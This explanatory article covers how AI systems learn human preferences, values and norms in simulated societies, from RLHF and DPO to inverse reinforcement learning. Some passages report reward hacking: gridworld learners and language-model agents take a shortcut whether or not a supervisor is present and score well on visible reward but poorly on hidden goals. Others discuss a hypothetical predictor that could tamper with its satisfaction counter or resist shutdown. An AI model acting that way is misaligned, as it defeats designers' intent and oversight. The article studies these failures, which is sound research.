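# Learning human preferences in simulated societies of AI agents

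## What a simulated society is and how preferences are learned in one

A simulated society is a computer environment in which several artificial agents interact over time. Social scientists build such societies to study how people behave in groups. AI researchers also use them to teach an AI system what people want, or to find out how that teaching goes wrong. The agents may be small programs that learn by trial and error on a grid, or language models that play townspeople, voters or customers.

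*Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated society of a hundred language-model agents on a ten-by-ten grid. One agent receives a contested or risky question, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught, and drafts an answer. Nearby agents rate the draft from 1 to 7 and explain why, and the first agent uses their feedback to revise its answer. The researchers then train a separate, smaller language model on the drafts, ratings, criticisms and revisions. No human rates anything while the simulation runs. For most work in this field, it remains an open question whether a model trained this way has learned what people prefer, or only what language models write when a prompt asks them for a rating.

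### Agents and their worlds

An agent is a program that chooses actions, and the environment is everything those actions can affect. The state is a description of the environment at one moment. After each action the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. In reinforcement learning the agent starts with more or less random behaviour and adjusts it over many attempts to increase the total reward. The environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) are about the simplest in which an agent can learn this way. They are boards of at most ten by ten cells, on which an agent moves left, right, up or down. Reaching the goal cell adds 50 points and each step subtracts 1, so a ten-step route earns 40 points and a longer route earns less.

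A grid like this becomes a society when it contains several agents whose rewards depend on one another's moves. This makes learning harder, because each agent has to adapt to neighbours whose behaviour is also changing.

Language-model agents differ in that the model has already learned a great deal of human behaviour from its training text, and in most simulations the model itself does not change from one step to the next. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put twenty-five such agents into Smallville, a small town in the style of the computer game The Sims. In one example of a step, an agent named Isabella is making breakfast when a user of the simulation sets the state of her stove to "burning".

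The program that runs Isabella records the burning stove as a sentence, with the time, in a running log, the memory stream. It then searches the log for older entries that bear on the situation. Every entry gets a score with three equally weighted parts:

- recency, which shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the entry (so to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week);
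- importance, a mark from 1 to 10 that the language model gave the entry when it went into the log;
- relevance, the similarity between the entry and the present situation, which the program computes from numerical encodings of the two texts.

The program rescales each part to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. It puts the entries with the highest totals into a prompt, along with descriptions of the current situation and Isabella's character. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the character description anchors the agent's behaviour because it appears in every prompt. The model continues the prompt with a sentence stating Isabella's next action, which is to turn off the stove. The game engine then works out a path, walks her figure across the kitchen and switches the stove to off. Two or three times per game day, the program also prompts the model to draw general conclusions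 from recent entries and adds them to the log.

Everything that distinguishes Isabella from her neighbours is therefore text, so faults in the text affect how she behaves. The most common such faults that Park and colleagues found were that the program failed to retrieve the right memory, the model added invented details to one, or a character spoke too formally because of the underlying chatbot. The character descriptions matter just as much. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to get them. Researchers can write them by hand, which is flexible but slow. They can have a language model generate them from a few samples, which is quick but gives less control over who ends up in the town. Or they can convert records of real people into prompts, as one group did with the race, gender, age and state of residence of respondents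 to the American National Election Studies.

The designers must also choose the order of turns. In Smallville, every agent states an action at each time step, while in Liu and colleagues' society a draft comes first, then feedback, then revision.

### Preferences, values and norms

What is learned may be called a preference, a value or a norm, but these terms have different meanings. A preference is one person's ranking of one outcome above another. A value is a general standard, such as fairness or safety, that a person uses to judge many outcomes. A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow and enforce on one another.

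A diner in a country where customers tip would rather keep her five dollars than leave them, which is a preference. She thinks employers, not customers, should pay waiters, and that judgement comes from a value, fairness. She tips anyway to avoid her companions' frowns, which enforce a norm. A learner that sees only her payments will conclude that she likes tipping. As an economist might point out, she does prefer to tip at this table once the frowns are counted, but that preference wrongly predicts that she will tip when she eats alone in a town she will never visit again.

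### Learning from paired comparisons

Preference learning means fitting a model of what people want to their choices, ratings or behaviour. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) sorts human feedback into labels (the correct answer), rewards (a score for one output), demonstrations (a recording of an expert doing the task) and comparisons (a preference for one output over another). Comparisons suit language models because people can often tell quickly which of two answers is better, even when they could not write a good answer themselves or score answers consistently.

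To turn comparisons into scores, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer to a question has a hidden score r, and that a person picks answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the probability of choosing A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one question therefore changes no prediction. This means we cannot learn from comparisons within each question whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another.

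In practice only the choices are known, so the scores have to be estimated from them. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, assigns a score to each answer. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if she chose B.

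The method loses some information. Ji and colleagues relay an example in which option A always yields a value of 1, while option B yields 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%. B is worth 4 on average, but a rater who compares single outcomes picks A 60% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The data don't record how much better the preferred outcome was. The fit also doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's wavering. Sixty people who firmly want A and forty who firmly want B produce the same gap of 0.41 as one person who picks A 60% of the time.

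### From comparisons to a trained model

In supervised fine-tuning, trainers collect answers they consider good and adjust the model to predict them piece by piece, which requires no comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts this with methods that act on whole responses, which teach the model what makes one response better than another and what to avoid.

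The best known of those methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The trainers fit a reward model to human comparisons, have the language model produce answers, and adjust it towards those that score highly. They subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was fitted on. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and optimising a proxy too hard produces answers that score well but that people do not like.

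Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model by a piece of algebra. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the RLHF objective: the best possible model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities for that question add up to one. Solving for the score gives

r = β × ln(new probability / original probability) + a term that depends only on the question

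The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so the last term cancels. The remaining expression is in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and the trainers can fit it directly to the comparisons. The experiments in the original paper used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small now. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with being simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

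Any of these methods can use ratings from a language model instead of a person, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. The neighbours in the opening example are judges of this kind. They are prompted to rate how far an answer agrees with "shared social values", defined in the prompt as being harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. Human preferences therefore entered the simulation through the researchers who wrote that list and through the people whose ratings had shaped some of the models behind the neighbours.

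### From Sugarscape to Smallville

People were simulating societies on computers before any of these training methods existed. In *Growing Artificial Societies*, Epstein and Axtell (1996) put agents on a landscape of sugar with a single rule of movement: go to the place within sight that holds the most sugar and eat what is there. Each agent had its own range of vision and metabolism, and died when its sugar ran out. This produced a skewed distribution of wealth and, with a few more rules, tribes, combat and trade. *The Gods of Sugarscape* (Peterson, 1996) reports that when the agents traded sugar for a second good, spice, the average price settled down if they could live forever, but never did when the modellers gave them finite lives and let their preferences change.

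Peterson interviewed two economists who raised points that are still debated. Thomas Schelling observed that such a model can show that norms may arise from very primitive behaviour, but not how real norms arose. Sidney Winter suspected that, past a certain point, understanding human organisation better would require smarter agents.

The safety gridworlds of 2017 do not fit neatly into this history. Liu and colleagues describe them as a simulation of human society, but Leike and colleagues deliberately left out problems that involve several learning agents or learning a reward, because they found both harder to express on a grid. The gridworlds did add a second score. Each environment gives the agent a reward and also computes a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. The two reinforcement learners that Leike and colleagues tested learned to earn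 the reward but did poorly on the performance function wherever the two differed.

Smallville supplied Winter's smarter agents. Its designers made Isabella intend to hold a Valentine's Day party and gave another character, Maria, a crush on a third. Over two game days, the agents passed on invitations, decorated the café and asked each other to go, and five of them arrived at the right time. A conventional game would have needed a script for each character. But Isabella's behaviour is harder to trace than that of an agent in Sugarscape, where the movement rule fits into one sentence and anyone can work out what follows from it, because the rule she acts by lies somewhere in the weights of a language model.

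### Three jobs for a simulation

Researchers who want to teach machines human preferences use simulations for three purposes, and a simulation that works well for one may be useless for another.

One use of a simulated society is to supply training signal. Liu and colleagues got 169,000 training samples from theirs without paying anyone to write or rate them. For this use, the answers that score well in the simulation must be ones real people would want, and this must stay true after a model has been trained hard to score well, but the simulated people need not resemble anyone in particular. Liu and colleagues warn that publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream judgements, and that their society treats norms as fixed.

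A simulation can also replace people as subjects of a study or raters of a product. The agents must then resemble real people in the respect under study, and only a comparison with real people can establish that they do. The evaluation of Smallville tested whether the agents were believable, which is a much weaker property. An agent could be believable as a pharmacist and still vote differently from real pharmacists. Park and colleagues advise designers to use such agents to complement stakeholders, not to replace them.

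The remaining use of a simulated society is as a test bed in which the true preferences are known. Researchers write the preferences down, hide them from the learner and check afterwards whether its behaviour satisfies them. With real people, nobody has such a record to check against. The agents in a test bed don't have to be lifelike, but the learner must not be able to read the preferences directly, and the failures that occur must be of a kind that also occurs outside the simulation. Researchers learn nothing new about what people want from a test bed, because they wrote the preferences themselves.

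Researchers still use the gridworlds for this purpose, now with language models as the agents. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of them, including one in which an item worth 5 visible points makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. It also adds parallel cases from office work, such as a database migration. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran four models from 2025 through the whole set without telling them the objective. In one environment, a shortcut crosses a tile that deducts points only when a supervisor is present, though the designers want the agent to always avoid it. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score, out of about 40 possible on each. Reinforcement learning on smaller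 models tended to widen the gap.

Part of the gap might exist only because the models had no instructions. Çağatan and Zhao checked this on a racing task, where one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, had scored −9.06 on the hidden measure. When they told it to complete laps, it scored 21.96, still less than half of what its reasoning version scored without instructions.

A good hidden score also needs careful interpretation. In the environment that tests whether an agent lets itself be switched off, the same reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged 41.27, about the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it scored well because it mistook the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked straight onto it. When it could no longer move, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

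## Inferring an agent's values from what it does

Inferring an agent's preferences from its actions always risks error, because those actions also depend on its beliefs and skill. For example, someone who watched Qwen3-235B-Thinking walk onto the switch-off tile but didn't read its written reasoning might have wrongly concluded that it didn't mind being off. The approach is still attractive because people leave records of their behaviour everywhere, and gathering those records takes less effort than asking people to compare thousands of pairs of answers.

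### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning runs reinforcement learning backwards: the program observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each possible action. In the inverse problem, the learner must infer the reward from the other parts of the process and either the policy itself or sequences of states and actions produced by following it.

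The learner also needs an assumption about how the agent gets from reward to action. The simplest is that the agent always takes the best action. A more forgiving assumption, which maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses, is that the agent makes random errors and that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones:

P(action) is proportional to exp(η × total reward the agent can expect after that action)

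This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. η measures how reliably the agent chooses the best action. The agent picks at random when η is zero and almost always picks the best action when η is very high.

### A separate reward for each value

A single reward function combines everything an agent cares about into one number. To learn values, researchers use a multi-objective decision process, in which the reward is a vector (a list of numbers, one for each value). A value system is a set of weights on these numbers, and the agent acts to maximise their weighted sum.

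The learner has to find out what counts as safe, fair, or fast in a given situation (grounding) and how much the agent cares about, for example, safety compared with speed (weighting). Two people who agree on which roads are dangerous can still drive differently because they weigh safety against speed differently.

Suppose a driver can choose between three routes, and puts weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety.

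| Route | Speed | Safety | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6w |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 − w |
| C | 2 | 7 | 7 − 5w |

She takes B, so the learner can infer only that w is between 0.25 and 0.571. B beats C only if w is above 0.25, and it beats A only if 6 − w is greater than 2 + 6w, which means that w is below 4/7, or 0.571. If roadworks close B tomorrow, the learner can't predict whether she will take A or C, because she switches between those two at w = 0.455, inside that range.

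More choices can narrow the range if people with different weights would choose differently. If the city opens a route that scores 6 for speed and 5 for safety and she still takes B, then w is below 0.5. But a choice between routes that score (4, 4) and (6, 6) doesn't narrow the range, because everyone takes the second, whatever their weights.

The grounding can also be wrong. Suppose the driver thinks B's safety is 5 because she once saw an accident there, while the learner assumes 6. For her, B is worth 5 at any weight. If her w is 0.53, route A is worth 5.18 and she takes it. By the learner's table, only drivers with w above 0.571 take A, so it overestimates how much she cares about speed. This error about her values comes from a disagreement about a fact, and the learner can't detect it from this one observation.

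A driver's values can be easier to infer if she makes random mistakes than if she never does. Suppose w is 0.4, so that A, B and C are worth 4.4, 5.6 and 5, and she chooses by the exponential rule with η = 1. Over many days she takes B 54% of the time, C 30% and A 16%. The logarithm of the ratio between B and A is 1.2, which must equal 4 − 7w, so w is exactly 0.4. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves out experts who never err because the randomness is what makes the reward identifiable. The paper also shows that a wrong guess about η does limited harm, because the choice probabilities depend only on η multiplied by the reward. If a driver is half as reliable as the learner assumes, the learner infers rewards that are half as large but still gets the right ratio of speed to safety.

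### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

Journeys with many steps add an ambiguity of their own. Give the driver 3 extra points whenever she drives onto a certain bridge and take 3 away whenever she leaves it. Every trip that starts and ends off the bridge earns the same total as before, so she drives exactly as she did. In general, we can attach any number Φ to each state and change the reward to

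new reward = old reward + β × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ of the present state

where β is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem: even an agent that follows the assumed model perfectly reveals its reward only up to a change of this form. More data from the same environment do not help.

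The ambiguity is harmless until circumstances change. If the city builds a car park on the bridge, a driver with the altered reward could end her trip there and keep her 3 points. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an estimated reward can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions about changes like this. The paper also reports a 2021 proof that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the learner observes the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. It notes that some predictions are the same under every reward that fits.

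### Firefighters and Shanghai drivers

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) address both tasks, first grounding and then weighting. They assume that someone has already listed the relevant values and that all agents ground them in the same way. They also assume that a journey's score on a value is the sum of its steps' scores, that a value system is a weighted sum with no negative weights, and that agents consider anything else only to break ties.

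A weighted sum lets a large gain on a minor value outweigh a small loss on a major one. In the researchers' running example, a trip through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller to whom efficiency matters twice as much still takes the motorway, which totals −5.4 against −5.6 for the city centre. The researchers caution that such weights depend on the units, so "twice as important" has no meaning until the grounding is fixed. If we measure time in units half as long, the efficiency scores double, and the same weights of 2 and 1 favour the city centre by −9.2 to −9.6.

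They learn the grounding from comparisons, because behaviour shows which option came first but little about the order of the rest (as with A and C above). For each value, an expert compares two journeys and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one of them is. A neural network scores every step, a program adds up the scores for each journey, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the totals into a number. Training moves that number towards the expert's. An answer of 0.73 means here that the first journey is better by one point, whereas in RLHF it would mean that 73% of raters would choose the first journey.

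The size of the difference matters because the learner will later add the values together. Suppose it ranks the three routes' safety correctly but learns scores of 2, 3 and 7 instead of 2, 6 and 7. Then B beats A only if w is below 0.25 and beats C only if w is above 0.571, so no weight would explain a driver who takes B. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the answers are exact, a chain of comparisons links all the journeys, and training reaches the minimum, then the learned totals for those journeys differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any ranking. Real experts can't report such exact numbers, so the researchers suggest that people could rate each journey on a scale and approximate answers could be computed from the ratings.

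For the weights they use a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and repeats four steps:

1. Combine the value rewards into one reward, using the current weights.
2. Compute the policy of an agent with that reward.
3. Count how often this policy would take each action in each state, and compare the counts with those of the observed agent.
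4. Raise the weight of any value on which the observed agent scores more than the computed policy does, and lower the weight where it scores less.

They tested this in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise has seven possible actions and 1,200 possible states, which record details including the fire's intensity and the firefighter's injuries. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. While people remain in the building, evacuating them scores the full 1.0 for proximity, but its professionalism score falls by 0.2 with each step up in the fire's intensity. Learning more about a poorly known building scores 1.0 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity.

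The second simulation uses 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. Simulated drivers travel to a fixed destination and weigh sustainability (fuel), comfort and efficiency (time).

The researchers trained on 10,000 comparisons per value for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers, and ran everything ten times. They checked the learned grounding on 1,000 random pairs of journeys, combining the values with various weights. The learned and true groundings ranked the pairs the same way in 98.7 to 99.5% of cases for the firefighters and in all cases for the drivers, whose rewards are more simply related to the network's input features.

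The learned weights for six simulated firefighters were within 0.002 of the true weights, and the complete learned value systems ranked over 99% of pairs correctly. In both simulations, however, the researchers gave the algorithm the agents' exact policies instead of samples of their behaviour. This probably matters, because firefighters who cared only about professionalism averaged 4.89 on that value over a run, while those who cared only about proximity still averaged 4.26. A learner that saw a few shifts of a real fire crew would have to detect differences of that size despite a good deal of chance variation.

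### Values that go together

For the ten Shanghai drivers, the algorithm reproduced the observed behaviour with no error in the visit counts, but some of the weights it found were wrong. Here are five of the drivers, with the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs of journeys ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
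| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.286, 0.667, 0.047 | 99.6% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between efficiency and sustainability. Cars use less fuel on faster roads, so a segment that scores well on one tends to score well on the other, and the algorithm can shift weight between them without changing the route. This is a milder version of the choice between (4, 4) and (6, 6).

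This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict routes through this network, but it can matter when the weights are used for something else. The driver in the top row doesn't care about fuel at all, yet the learned weights imply that he would give up one unit of efficiency for a little over three units of sustainability. If the city opened a slow road that saves a lot of fuel, an assistant that planned his trips with those weights could send him down it, and he would be annoyed. The remedy is to observe him where efficiency and sustainability favor different routes. A designer can add such a choice to a simulation in an afternoon, but a researcher who has only a city's traffic records has to hope that they contain one.

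The two simulations also leave out most of what makes a society. The roads have unlimited capacity, so no driver gets in another's way. When agents do affect one another, their behaviour reveals less about their values. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers an agent that responds to another agent's mixture of actions, so its choices depend only on its average reward over that mixture. For example, a bridge might be worth 8 to a driver when it's empty and 2 when it's crowded, and be crowded half the time. If she has to choose before she knows which it is, she will behave just like a driver to whom it is always worth 5. To tell the two drivers apart, the learner must see how they respond when other drivers change their habits. The paper aims to recover a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses, rather than the exact reward, and shows that observing a single fixed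 pair of policies can be too little even for that.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a multicultural society may not have a shared grounding, and that it is unclear how far their results extend to real data. Finding one value system for a whole society is a further problem, because its members give conflicting weights to values.

### Training a learner on agents with known preferences

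In these studies, researchers wrote an algorithm and tested it on simulated agents. A more ambitious idea is to train the learner itself on such agents. A designer would fill many virtual worlds with agents, give each one known preferences, and use deep learning to train a predictor to infer what a neighboring agent wants and help that agent get it. The designer would then move the predictor to the real world, hoping it had learned the general skill of inferring someone's values.

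Supporters of this idea cite AlphaGo, which learned to play Go better than any human even though nobody could write down what makes a good position. They want to score the predictor on how well it satisfies the other agent's preferences, because a predictor rewarded only for accurate guesses might harm people in order to study them. The score would use the agent's initial preferences, so that changing them wouldn't raise the predictor's score. Supporters also hope the predictor would let people switch it off, because it would have learned that they don't want it to resist.

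One objection is that AlphaGo always had a score, because the rules of Go determine who won, while the predictor has one only inside the simulation, where the designer can look up the answer. Supporters reply that engineers have trained the controller of a robot hand in simulations with widely varying physics and then used it on a real hand. The analogy seems weak to me. Friction and mass vary along known dimensions, but the ways in which people differ are hard to list, and no one knows whether human preferences lie within the range of the programmed ones.

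Critics also point out that two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training. One predictor might aim to satisfy the other agent, and another might aim to raise the number in the computer's memory that records the agent's satisfaction. The two behave differently only once they are capable enough to reach the memory. Scoring by the agent's initial preferences doesn't rule this out, because the score determines which behaviour is rewarded in training but not which goal the predictor acquires. Capability is a further problem, because a predictor must be able to model a person to learn human values, and one that capable may be dangerous before it has learned them.

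The most far-reaching objection is that people don't always do what they want. A smoker who wants to quit may smoke every day and complain about it. If all the virtual agents in training do what they want, the predictor will learn that he wants to smoke and enjoys complaining. To get the intended answer, the designer must include agents with addictions they would rather not have. The designer must also include agents that show every other way people act against their own wishes, which requires a theory of human error before training starts.

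### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner could not also work out that theory from behaviour, however much it observed. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. The learner sees only the resulting policy, though they generously assume that it knows this policy for every situation.

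Many pairs of planner and reward function fit any given policy. Suppose a driver always takes the fastest route. She might be rational and like speed, or she might dislike speed and be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what she likes least. She might also be indifferent to speed, with a planner that outputs "take the fastest route" whatever she wants. If the pair (p, R) fits the policy, then so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The planner that ignores what she wants fits with any reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

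This problem is harder than the one in the bridge example, where a learner that knew how the agent planned could make progress by observing it in a second environment. Here the policy already covers every environment, and the anti-rational driver behaves just like the rational one in all of them, so more observation can't distinguish the two. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about corrupted rewards to show how much this matters in practice. For any policy, there is some reward function under which the policy's loss, compared with the best policy, is at least half of the worst possible loss. A learner that can't rule out any reward function therefore can't rule out a loss that large, whatever policy it follows.

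Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out silly hypotheses such as the anti-rational driver. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and by this measure the silly explanations are among the simplest. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another few produce a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else. Flipping two signs takes almost no code, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), whatever the truth is.

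They also argue that the explanation we would accept is longer than these, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to include such facts. It also has to say which of these patterns are errors, though cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds. The shortest program that reproduces the behaviour can leave out that classification.

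This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann state its conclusion as a conjecture. A critic can reply that the argument works only if the true explanation is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. That program may also be very long, perhaps because it has to contain the person's real wants and planning. The critic can add that the same reasoning seems to imply that simplicity is no guide to physics, since one could "explain" the universe with an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people accept that conclusion.

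The reply weakens the conjecture, but it doesn't help with the flipped signs. Banning the known silly pairs by hand isn't enough either, because one can build others, such as one whose planner is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest. The problem also differs from physics, because any pair that fits can be used to predict what a person will do, but helping her requires knowing which part is the preference and which the mistake. It may be that nothing in her brain corresponds to that division, in which case the division is partly a judgement about what we should respect in her.

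People constantly make such judgements about each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. An example would be that someone who regrets a habit and has tried to stop probably doesn't want it. A learner would need an assumption like this to treat the smoker's complaints as evidence about his wishes rather than as just more behaviour.

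### Why a simulation hides the problem

In a simulation, the designer decides how the agents err. The firefighters in the study by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues choose by the exponential rule, and the algorithm that infers their weights assumes the same rule. Recovering the weights to within 0.002 is therefore good evidence that the algorithm can infer them when the planner is known, but no evidence that it could separate a real firefighter's values from her fatigue or fear.

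The driver with w = 0.4, who prefers route B and errs at random, shows how much the designer's choice matters. A learner that assumes random errors infers her weight correctly. If the designer changes her program so that she oversleeps on 60% of days and always rushes down route A on those days, but behaves as before on the others, she takes A about two days in three. The same learner's best fit for w is then about 0.67, which means she cares twice as much about speed as about safety, though she was programmed to care more about safety. If the designer adds oversleeping to the learner's model, it finds 0.4 again. The learner can succeed in either test if its model of error matches the driver's program, and the designer chooses whether it does. A real driver has no program to check the model against, and the hypothesis that he likes speed on some mornings fits his choices as well as oversleeping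 does.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this behavioural misspecification, meaning that the observed policy does not come from the decision model the learner assumes. The learner still arrives at a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own. Small departures are tolerable. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, then the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the expert's own performance does. This result covers a demonstrator who is slightly confused about the task, but not a habit that moves the apparent weight from 0.4 to 0.67.

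Mistaken beliefs cause the same trouble as mistaken planning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies agents whose beliefs about the world are unknown. It considers all the beliefs that fit an agent's past behaviour and derives a set of actions the agent might take in a new situation, rather than a single prediction. A learner of values could similarly report that w lies between 0.25 and 0.571, or even between 0.4 and 0.67 depending on whether the driver oversleeps.

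A designer can use a simulation to expose the problem, for example by giving the simulated people errors that the learner's model does not contain and measuring how far the inferred weights are from the true ones. This test shows how sensitive a method is to the errors the designer thought of, but finding out which errors real people make requires studies of real people.

In a simulation, researchers can also look inside the agent, which is impossible with a human subject. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house, and only two particular cards in Bob's hand could beat it. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his manner that he holds the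 winning cards. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, yet Alice is rational in both cases and takes the same action.

If Alice is a program, the designer can read the code to tell which version it is. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half. This works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, which the designer knows because she named it. If Alice is a human or is played by a language model, there are no such labels on the parts of the brain or the model's weights.

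## Norms and concern for others learned among interacting agents

Someone watching a group of agents can learn from how the others react to an agent's choices, not just from the choices themselves, which are all that a single agent provides. If a driver parks across the pavement and three passers-by shout at her, a newcomer learns something about the local rules even if he can't tell what she wanted. Such a reaction is called a sanction, and a learner can work out a norm from sanctions without anyone stating it.

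### How punishment teaches a rule

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues tried this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), using a game where sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so the others can see what it has been doing. Agents can also fire a beam at their neighbours. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards takes away 10 of its points.

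Norms develop in four steps:

1. Whenever one agent has another in range, the program records what the first one saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives all these records, as if through gossip.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and predicts whether an agent in that position would fire.
3. An agent earns a bonus for firing when its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 50% or more. It pays a penalty, twice as large in the main experiments, for firing when the probability is lower.
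4. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches each agent to avoid whatever gets it hit.

The designers never specify a correct colour. If the agents happen to hit grey neighbours slightly more often at first, the classifiers learn this pattern, all the agents start to earn bonuses for hitting grey agents, and those that eat without planting are punished more often.

Over 20 runs, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average. The agents also earned more in total than ordinary reinforcement learners, even after subtracting losses from being punished. They fired about as often as the ordinary learners, so the gain came from a change in whom they hit. The method also raised earnings in a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. In that game, the benefit was smaller when agents learned only from sanctions they had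 personally seen.

The researchers had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because otherwise the group's earnings rose and then fell. One possible reason is that nobody punishes a behaviour that has disappeared, so the classifiers stop predicting that the group disapproves of it.

### Why pointless rules can help

Many rules that groups enforce protect nobody. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if one agent's compliance directly benefits another, and silly if it doesn't. Their example, drawn from ethnographic research, is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. On nine foraging trips the men carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun. They smoke the feathers, which seems to serve no purpose, and use only dark ones. The one man who makes extra-long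 arrows with bright feathers is mocked and doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. An AI system that inferred what arrows are for and left out the useless steps would make working arrows but violate the Awá's moral code.

To find out how silly rules might be useful, the researchers simulated groups of 100 agents that meet in random pairs. One agent in each pair is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is the type that punishes. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change, but the victim still learns the bystander's type. Members benefit from staying in the group only if more than half of the members are punishers, and no member knows the true share.

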